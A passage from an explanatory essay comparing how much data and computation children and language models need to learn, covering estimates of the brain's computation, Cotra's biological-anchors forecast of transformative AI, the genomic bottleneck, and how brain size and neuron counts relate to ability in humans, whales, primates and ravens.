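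Video provides some of what is missing. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match what a child saw with what the child heard at the same moment, using 61 hours of recordings from a camera on the child's head, less than a week of waking life. According to *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026), the network could pick the right picture for a word from four choices 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on a huge number of captioned images, scored only 66.7% on the same test, partly because some of the pictures were ambiguous.

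Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts of over 500 hours of video from three children. On a harder test with 41 kinds of object, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%, so networks could learn from each child's data. But they were poor at recognizing objects outside the child's surroundings, scoring between 28% and 37% on photographs of objects against a plain white background. Children can usually recognize a ball in a picture book after playing with one at home.

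A few thousand clear examples may matter more than hours of loosely related speech. Of the three children, the one whose network did best had about 9,300 moments when the words closely matched the picture, compared with 3,200 and 3,500 for the others, although the average match between words and pictures was nearly the same for all three. The parents of the child whose network did worst often talked about things that weren't in view. With only three children, this evidence is suggestive at most.

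### Active learning, the senses and learning rules

A child can choose what to learn from. A toddler can point at something to find out what it is called, and one who says "goed" may hear "went" in reply. During pretraining, a language model learns from whatever text comes next, including much that it can already predict. Sorscher and colleagues' experiments showed that choosing training examples can, in principle, make a large difference. Rewards for curiosity have also helped AI agents. According to the LessWrong post, an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 old Atari games, including some that earlier systems had failed at.

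The evidence that children need conversation is mixed. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as proof that exposure to speech isn't enough. Such children may hear plenty of speech on television but have few people to talk to. But the finding in the title of *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* suggests that children can learn some language from overheard speech. That article also cites experiments in which children learned new words by the age of two from watching other people, but notes that the conditions were easy. Usually there was only one word to learn, and the speaker stressed it, repeated it and pointed to what it named. Conversation probably helps children use data well, but nobody has shown that it reduces the amount they need by a factor of a thousand.

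The senses could help by connecting words to things people perceive. A child who already knows horses and stripes needs to see only one zebra to learn the word. A model that reads only text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". This could account for some of the difference in the number of words needed. Any such benefit doesn't depend on the huge number of bytes the eyes deliver, because people born blind also learn language well. BabyLM's picture entries are a weak test of the idea, since half the words in the organizers' picture dataset were captions for photographs that no child had been looking at.

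The brain may also have a better learning rule. Language models learn by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network to work out how each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else, though nobody knows what. According to the LessWrong post, this probably doesn't explain much, because the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed perform no better than backpropagation on AI chips. But this evidence covers only the rules proposed so far, and the brain may use a different one.

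AI systems that learn a model of their surroundings show how much the learning method can affect the amount of data needed. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns to predict the effects of its actions, uses those predictions to plan, and reuses past games for further training. After the equivalent of about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was 29% above the human baseline. But its results varied widely between games. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

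Byrnes objects to using such programs to explain how people learn from so little data. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and if a later program needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still count the imagined ones. A person can't play millions of games in their head, and they take in little of their surroundings while replaying a memory. On this view, these programs, like ensembles, use more compute to learn from less data, and it remains unclear how a brain does so well without imagining as many games.

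### Learning from a few examples in context

The LessWrong post argues that much of the gap comes from comparing people, who start with a lifetime of knowledge, with networks that start with none. Its best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who kept the rules of a simple video game but changed its graphics so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but with the main visual cues hidden they took more than 20 and explored almost at random. A learning program from the same study, which had never relied on such knowledge, was largely unaffected when the objects became unrecognizable.

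A large pretrained language model also starts with a lot of knowledge, and it can learn small new tasks from as few examples as a person needs. If a prompt explains an invented notation and gives one worked example, the model will often use the notation correctly from then on. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, but the text in its context changes the network's internal activity and therefore its predictions.

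This is a good reply to the claim that every new skill takes a model thousands of examples, but what a model learns in context usually disappears when the session ends. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel describes writing essays with a model that makes bad suggestions for the first few paragraphs, then begins to make good ones after seeing his corrections. In the next session, it starts over. Mowshowitz replies that Patel could get much further with better tools, for example by saving a description of his style. Notes can preserve what someone can write down, but it is hard to see how they could replace the years of practice it takes to become a surgeon or a pianist.

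Learning in context also depends on a large amount of pretraining, so it doesn't show that models can do without that data. Choshen and colleagues report that this ability is hard to instil in models of BabyLM's size. Large models may therefore match people at picking up a small new task only because they have already trained on tens of thousands of times as much language. Evolution may explain part of this difference, but people still acquire the ability to learn quickly without reading trillions of words.

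## The brain's computation, a lifetime of learning and evolution

People learn from far less text than language models do, but they may use at least as much computation. One common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, roughly three times GPT-3's training compute. That figure could easily be a hundred times too high or too low, and it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it began learning.

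### Counting signals at synapses

A brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how many FLOP per second would let a computer do any task that a human brain can do, if it had the right software. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

| | Low | High |
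|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP needed to simulate each signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A signal here is an electrical pulse, or spike, arriving from another neuron. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used rates like that for the whole brain. But the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average such rates. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

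Carlsmith's central guess is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of the range. He thinks this is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These figures estimate how much compute is sufficient, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few a better design would need.

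### What one signal is worth

The low estimate treats each signal as a single addition. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, so a simulation can add that amount to a running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The numbers can also have low precision. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 different strengths.

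The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition leaves out. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, so two spikes have a larger combined effect if they arrive close together. By one estimate, simulating this takes 40 FLOP per spike.

There is more disagreement about what the neuron does with its inputs. Most synapses are on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, and dendrites may combine signals in complicated ways before the neuron fires. Carlsmith gives costs for several models of a single neuron, which we can multiply by 100 billion neurons:

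| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | For the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | 5,000–13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Tracks the flow of charged particles through its membrane | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep networks trained to imitate neurons | 10⁷–10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸–10²¹ |

If a brain simulation needed the deep networks in the last row, the central estimate would be at least a thousand times too low. But a deep network may be an inefficient way to imitate a neuron. Similarly, simulating one transistor in detail takes thousands of FLOP, even though a chip needs many transistors to do a single FLOP.

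Neuroscientists don't yet know how much biological detail matters in a model of the brain. Researchers have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Some of the experts he consulted started from simple models and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full biology and wanted evidence that anything could be left out.

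Physics provides a looser limit. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 10²² bits per second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more than about 10²² FLOP per second, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

### A lifetime compared with a training run

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At the central estimate, a brain therefore does 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP by that age, with a range of 10²² to 10²⁶. We can also turn this around and ask how long a brain would take to do as much computation as a training run:

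| Training run | FLOP | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP per second | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 980 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1,900 years | 19 years | 10 weeks |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7,900 years | 79 years | 10 months |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 320,000 years | 3,200 years | 32 years |

The figure for PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, comes from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. By the central estimate of the brain's computation, training PaLM took more computation than a person's brain performs by the age of 32. Matching those 32 years by the highest estimate would take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

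PaLM stored more facts than any person knows, but it couldn't learn a new job over several months as most people can. If the central estimate is about right, two learners can use similar amounts of computation and end up with very different abilities, so total compute alone would not explain what a learner can do. If the highest estimate is right, PaLM's training used less computation than a brain does in a year, and we can learn much less from comparing it with an adult.

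The brain also does more computation per token of language than GPT-3 did in training. By age 20, a brain has done about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the central estimate, and a person who has heard and read a lot has taken in about 570 million tokens. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per token, compared with 10¹² for GPT-3. Most of the brain's computation is for seeing, moving and other things besides language, but even if only a tenth is for language, the brain does about a hundred times as much per token as GPT-3. This is consistent with experiments in which Kim and colleagues used extra compute to make up for a shortage of text, though the gains were far too small to close the gap with people.

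### Forecasting AI from the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used estimates like these to predict when companies could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept": whatever compute "trained" the brain must be enough to train a general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, so she considered six possibilities and estimated the FLOP each would imply with the methods of 2020:

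| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁷ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about half a minute | 10³¹ |
| Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

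The three estimates for brain-sized networks extend the scaling laws of the time, but differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A model learning to write sentences gets useful feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might not get any for a year, so each training example takes far more computation.

For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and the computation each one did:

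10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure per animal is so low because Cotra used a nematode worm as the average ancestor, since most animals have been tiny. PaLM's training compute was 17 orders of magnitude smaller than the total for evolution. CeSIA reports that Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%.

Cotra raised the lifetime estimate from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and physics that a model has to learn. She also noted that manufactured things tend to take far more energy to produce than their natural counterparts.

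*Open Thread 422* quotes an objection to the last kind of comparison from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far machines lag behind brains partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the like. These comparisons had little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The objection is strong because an estimate of the compute needed with 2020 methods should depend on how good those methods were.

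Cotra forecast that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but that she greatly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. With corrected inputs, a later version of the model gives an arrival date of 2030.

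We can now roughly test her lifetime estimate. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, well above her 10²⁷. Yet economic growth has not sped up tenfold. Either a lifetime of computation isn't enough, even when multiplied by a thousand to allow for machines learning less well than brains, or models with the necessary abilities have yet to spread through the economy.

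### Cannell's ranking of brains and networks

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a simpler rule for brains and machines alike. A system's capability depends mainly on

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps in training or growing up. Cannell supported the rule with a list of animals and AI systems, of which these are the main entries:

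| System | Total operations, P |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DQN, which plays Atari games | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The order looks sensible, but that is weak evidence for the rule, because the list covers 14 powers of ten and many other measures would also put a worm, a bee, a cat and a person in that order. Only close neighbours on the list provide a real test, and their positions depend on rough guesses. For example, the raven's tenfold lead over the cat comes mostly from an assumption that ravens take five times as long to mature.

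The ranking of animals relative to AI systems is even less certain. For most of the animals, Cannell assumed 100 signals per synapse per second, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate, and the figure for people implies nearly the same rate. With Carlsmith's rates and one FLOP per signal, Cannell's count of 2 × 10¹⁴ human synapses gives 2 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ operations by age 32, which puts people below GPT-3. The order among the animals would stay the same, but every animal except the roundworm, which is already last, would fall below at least one AI system that it now outranks.

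Cannell had no independent scores for intelligence either. He imagined a panel of experts ranking the systems, and suggested that most people would place DQN near a honey bee or a lizard and VPT near a cat. Such judgments are hard to make. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the best human Go players but do nothing else, and there is no obvious scale for comparing its intelligence with a lizard's.

He says he chose the entries semi-randomly, before doing the calculations, which reduces the risk that he picked only those that fit. But he considered only successful systems, and this excluded any that used a lot of computation and achieved little. He deliberately added one exception, the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which learned nothing despite performing the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than anything else on the list.

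Elephants and pilot whales are also missing from the list, though their brains are larger than ours. Cannell discusses them separately and suggests, among other things, that pilot whales mature faster than people and have little chance to use tools in the open ocean. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second concerns an animal's surroundings, which P doesn't measure.

Cannell accepts that P only limits what a system can do, so Ethereum doesn't refute the rule. But better methods keep raising that limit. By one estimate discussed earlier, the compute needed to reach a given level in language modelling fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Two networks with the same P, trained a decade apart, could therefore have very different abilities. The ranking supports the claim that scale predicts capability when the differences in scale are enormous, as between a worm and a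 person. It can't show whether scale causes the differences in capability, because larger brains and newer networks differ from smaller and older ones in many other ways.

Cannell also used the rule to forecast that AI would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of general AI by 2032. The outcome of this forecast will test the rule much better than the list does.

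### What the genome can store

Perhaps people learn from so little data because evolution did most of the training in advance. On this view, a newborn's brain is like a pretrained model, and learning during childhood only adjusts it.

The genome is too small for evolution to have worked quite like that. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, and since each letter takes two bits, the whole text fits in 750 million bytes. That is much less than the space needed to describe a trained brain or even a large language model:

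| What has to be stored | Bytes | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 470 times |
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, at one bit each | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 17,000 times |
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 5.9 × 10¹³ | 78,000 times |
| Which neuron each synapse connects to, at 37 bits each | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 620,000 times |

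Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, and the genome must also describe the rest of the body. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) concludes that people are very unlikely to inherit the settings of their synapses individually.

A roundworm's genome, by contrast, is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Nine bits are enough to identify each neuron, so a complete list of connections would take about 8,000 bytes, while the genome holds about 25 million bytes.

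The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Evolved information about how to wire a brain must pass through the genome in every generation, so in a large brain it has to take the form of general rules. Similarly, a two-page knitting pattern can describe the 50,000 stitches of a jumper because most of them repeat, but it would be too short to list a separately chosen colour for every stitch.

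Zador thinks much of animals' behaviour comes from inborn structure, since many animals can do impressive things with almost no learning. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider can spin a web without having seen one.

### How a short code can save learning

A small amount of information can save a learner a great deal of data or computation. Programmers can describe the design of a Transformer in a few thousand bytes, which contain instructions for building the learner but none of its trained parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the older LSTM networks to Transformers reduced the compute needed for a large language model in 2023 by a factor of about 350.

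The genome has room for many such instructions. Cotra thinks evolution probably spent hundreds of millions of generations improving how animals learn, including the brain's architecture, what holds an animal's attention, how synapses change and how the brain develops during childhood. Drives can also take little genetic information to specify. A newly hatched chick tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. The genome only has to supply the tendency to follow, because the chick then learns what its mother looks like by seeing her.

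The genome could therefore explain much of people's sample efficiency without storing a trained network, though how much it does explain is unknown. The genome can hold at most 750 million bytes, but this doesn't limit how much learning the inherited information saves.

Cotra's genome-based estimate applies the same idea to AI by assuming that researchers could train a network that has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes but does as much computation as a brain. Each parameter would then take part in millions of operations per second, compared with perhaps a hundred in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, because if it were within reach, researchers would already have used a less extreme version to save a lot of money. She estimated that a version the size of a mouse brain that could learn new video games as quickly as a person would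 have cost about $2 million to train, yet nobody had one in 2020.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* considers what the genome's small size means for the size of AI models. The genome is too small for evolution to have tuned each synapse separately, so a model far smaller than the brain might match it. But neurons use a lot of energy, which creates selection pressure to make each one useful, so a model might instead need to be somewhat larger than the brain. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either conclusion.

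### Whether to count evolution as training

Whether to count evolution's computation depends on what is being compared. Repeating evolution to produce intelligence might take roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP, not including the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. But engineers can use the results of a search without repeating it. A child inherits evolution's results in a genome of less than a gigabyte, just as a company can use the Transformer without redoing the research that led to it.

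A person's lifetime is therefore more comparable to a training run, and evolution is more like the years of research before it. Neither the 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain nor the training compute of a model includes the computation used to find a good design.

The comparison is still uneven, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Human brains, already shaped by evolution, did an enormous amount of computation to produce that text, and this isn't counted in a model's training compute. An educated person also benefits from other people's thinking, but reads only a tiny fraction of what others have written. If we count evolution on the human side, we should count at least some of it on the model's side.

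## Brain size and ability across species and among people

The fourth premise of the argument from scale is that brains show the same relation between scale and ability as AI systems do. Comparisons between species partly support this. Among primates and among birds, species with larger brains tend to do better on tests, but ravens, whose brains are 25 times smaller than those of chimpanzees, did as well as chimpanzees on one of these tests. Among people, brain size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence scores.

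### Four ways to measure a brain

If brain mass measured intelligence, elephants and pilot whales should be smarter than people.

One solution is to allow for body size. A large animal has more muscle to control and more skin to feel with, so part of its brain may do work that adds nothing to its intelligence. The encephalization quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison introduced in 1973, divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body:

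EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

An average mammal has an encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual to expected brain mass, of about 1. For a person of 70 kilograms the expected brain mass is 204 grams, so a brain of 1,460 grams gives an EQ of 7.2.

The other solution is to count neurons in the whole brain or only in the cortex. Birds have no layered cortex like ours, so researchers count neurons in the pallium, the corresponding part of the bird brain.

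The human counts below come from four brains that Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues analysed in 2009. The elephant counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), and the pilot whale's higher count comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014). The raven count comes from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016).

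| | Brain mass | EQ | All neurons | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 2.4 | not counted | 37 billion or about 3 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7–8 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 2.2–2.5 | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | about 1 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
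| Honeybee | 1 mg | about 0.04 | about 1 million | no cortex |

(The chimpanzee's total and the pilot whale's lower figure are predictions from brain size. The EQs of the raven and the bee use the formula for mammals, which Jerison didn't design for insects.)

Humans rank third by brain mass, second by total neurons, and first by EQ. They also rank first by cortical neurons if the lower figure for the pilot whale is right.

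EQ has other problems. It gives elephants about the same score as camels and squirrels, and it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although great apes do better on most tests of reasoning. It also changes with body weight alone. A person who goes from 70 to 90 kilograms drops from an EQ of 7.2 to 6.1 without losing any ability. The elephant's score isn't settled either, since *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, puts it at about 2.0.

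### How researchers count neurons

Most of the counts in the table come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. Researchers grind a piece of brain in detergent until the cells break up and only their nuclei remain, floating in liquid. They stir the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. To find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, they use an antibody that sticks to neurons' nuclei. For example, 20 millilitres of liquid with 5 million nuclei per millilitre contain 100 million nuclei. If 10% of those are from neurons, the piece contained 10 million neurons.

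The older method, stereology, uses slices of intact tissue. Researchers count the neurons inside small frames placed at regular intervals, then multiply the average density by the volume of the region. In the pilot whale, Mortensen and colleagues found 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre of cortex and an average cortical volume of 1,209 cubic centimetres, which gives about 37 billion neurons.

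Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, among other things. But an elephant was found to have three times as many neurons as a person, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, perhaps because of its trunk or its very low-pitched calls. Its cortex had twice the mass of ours but a third of the neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that cortical neurons are what matter. That view is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing that the total put elephants far ahead of people, so the elephant isn't an independent test of it. The count also comes from a single animal.

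### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Brains of similar mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. A pig's brain weighs 68 grams and has 2.2 billion neurons, while a bonnet monkey's weighs 62 grams and has 3.8 billion, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of pigs, giraffes and their relatives. The two brains have nearly the same number of other cells.

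The difference grows with size. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give formulas for how the mass of the cortex (M) rises with its number of neurons (N):

M ∝ N^1.087 in primates

M ∝ N^1.576 in other mammals

A primate species with ten times as many cortical neurons as another primate species has a cortex about 12 times heavier. Among other mammals, the same difference in neuron number comes with a cortex about 38 times heavier. In most mammals, species with larger cortices have larger and more widely spaced neurons. Neuron size and spacing change little across primate species, so a large primate brain has far more neurons than another mammal's brain of the same mass.

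Humans fit the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that our brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with 86 billion neurons, and a normal ratio of neurons in the cerebellum to neurons in the cortex. The human brain is remarkable mainly for its total number of neurons, about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. Branwen used this finding to support the strong scaling hypothesis. If a human brain is a monkey's brain with more neurons, evolution may have made us intelligent by enlarging a design that already existed.

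The fit is loose, however. A formula for primates that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of our size, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted. Human counts also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Counting nuclei destroys the connections between cells, so a neuron count that is normal for a primate doesn't show that the rest of the brain is normal too.

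Scaling laws in AI hold for one network design at a time, and LSTMs and Transformers follow different curves. Primates and other mammals also seem to follow different curves, so brain size is informative only if we know what kind of brain it is.

### Two counts for the whale cortex

If pilot whales really have 37 billion cortical neurons, they have more than twice as many as the people in Azevedo's study. Mortensen and colleagues instead use human counts made by stereology, and find that the whales have almost twice as many neurons. They conclude that cortical neuron counts are of limited use for comparing the abilities of distantly related species.

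Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the earlier whale counts are too high. They dissolved half of a minke whale's brain, counting the neurons in 148 blocks of cortex separately, and estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons. An earlier stereological study gave 12.8 billion for the same species. For a cortex of that mass, the formula for other mammals predicts 3.4 billion neurons and the primate formula predicts 35.9 billion. In 2014, members of the same group predicted about 3 billion for the pilot whale. If these estimates are right, whales have about as many cortical neurons as baboons or elephants, and fewer than great apes.

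They blame the high estimates on too little sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in frames so small that many contained none. But too little sampling can't fully explain the high estimates. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons in each of ten whales, which gives a chance error of only about 7%. Chance error would also make some estimates too low and others too high, but all ten were between 29 and 46 billion neurons.

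A systematic error is more likely. For example, the outermost layer of a dolphin's cortex is unusually thick and has few neurons, so a study that gives every layer equal weight will overestimate the average density. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, a 2019 study of toothed whales, reported that the density in this layer of the common dolphin's cortex was only about a seventh of the average over all the layers. The low count could also have a systematic error, if the antibody missed neurons in the whale's cortex. The two minke studies' fairly close agreement on the number of other cells is a weak check on this, because 10 billion missed neurons would hardly show among 133 billion other cells. There is better evidence that the antibody works in the whale's cerebellum, where it gave a count of 54 billion neurons, well within the range expected for the cerebellum's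 size.

I think the lower figures are closer to the truth, mainly because the group predicted them before counting. But they are based on one minke whale, and nobody has checked them by counting the neurons in a dissolved pilot whale brain. An older direct count in a fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, the part of the cortex that contains most of its neurons. At that density, the minke whale would have 7 to 8 billion, which is between the two estimates and still only half the human number.

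Neurons may not be equivalent across species either. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites than a giraffe's, with fewer places to receive signals. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% of those in its relatives on land. If whale neurons use much of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water, counting them overstates how much they can compute.

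### Tests of primates and other mammals

*Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (2007), by Deaner, Isler and colleagues, tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted general cognitive ability in primates. An earlier study by members of the team had combined results from many laboratory tasks and found that some kinds of primate did better than others across a broad range of them, so the team could give each kind a single score for general ability. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex (most of the cortex) were both good predictors of that score, while the measures that corrected for body size were not.

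The corrected measures had a disadvantage, though. *Whatever you want*, a 2019 study of inconsistent results in this field, notes that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Correcting for body size therefore removes most of the variation, and measurement errors make up a larger share of what is left. Deaner himself thought some correction was probably necessary, because otherwise elephants and whales should be smarter than people.

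The usual correction for body size may be too large. *A farewell to EQ* (2021) compares adult males and females in primate species where one sex is much bigger, on the assumption that the two sexes are equally intelligent. Between the sexes, brain mass rises with body mass to the power of about 0.27, instead of the two thirds in Jerison's formula. An animal with twice the body mass would then need a brain 21% larger to be equally able, rather than 59% larger. This smaller correction fits the results of primate tests better than EQ does.

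The largest comparison is *The evolution of self-control* (2014), in which MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food several times under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it doesn't look in container B first.

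Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Brain size relative to the body had no significant effect across all the species, and social group size wasn't a strong predictor either. But 23 of the 36 species were primates, and the link between brain volume and success may depend on them. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, the link was significant among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Only the monkeys and apes did significantly better than chance in the A-not-B task. The other groups were small, so brain size may still matter in them, but these results give little reason to extend the primate result to mammals in general.

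### Ravens that matched the great apes

Only seven of MacLean's species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird. Here are their results beside some of MacLean's:

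| | Correct | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 cm³ |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 cm³ |

A jackdaw has about a hundredth of a gorilla's brain volume but scored slightly better on the test. Among the ten bird species tested by then, however, those with larger brains tended to score better, and absolute brain size again predicted scores better than relative size. In the commentary *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) concludes that brain size influences performance within a group of related animals but can't explain differences between groups.

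Neuron counts explain part of the discrepancy. Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The pallium also holds a larger share of their neurons, about 55% in a raven, while the human cortex holds 19%. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reanalyzes the bird counts and reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

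A chimpanzee's brain is 25 times larger than a raven's, but it has only five or six times as many cortical neurons as the raven has in its pallium, so counting neurons narrows the gap between the two species but doesn't close it. In one pair in the table, the species with more neurons did worse. Rhesus macaques have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, compared with the raven's 1.2 billion in its pallium, but succeeded only 80% of the time. Chappell suggests that bird neurons may process information faster because they are small and close together. If that is right, ability depends on the size and spacing of neurons as well as their number.

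### Whether one test can be fair to every species

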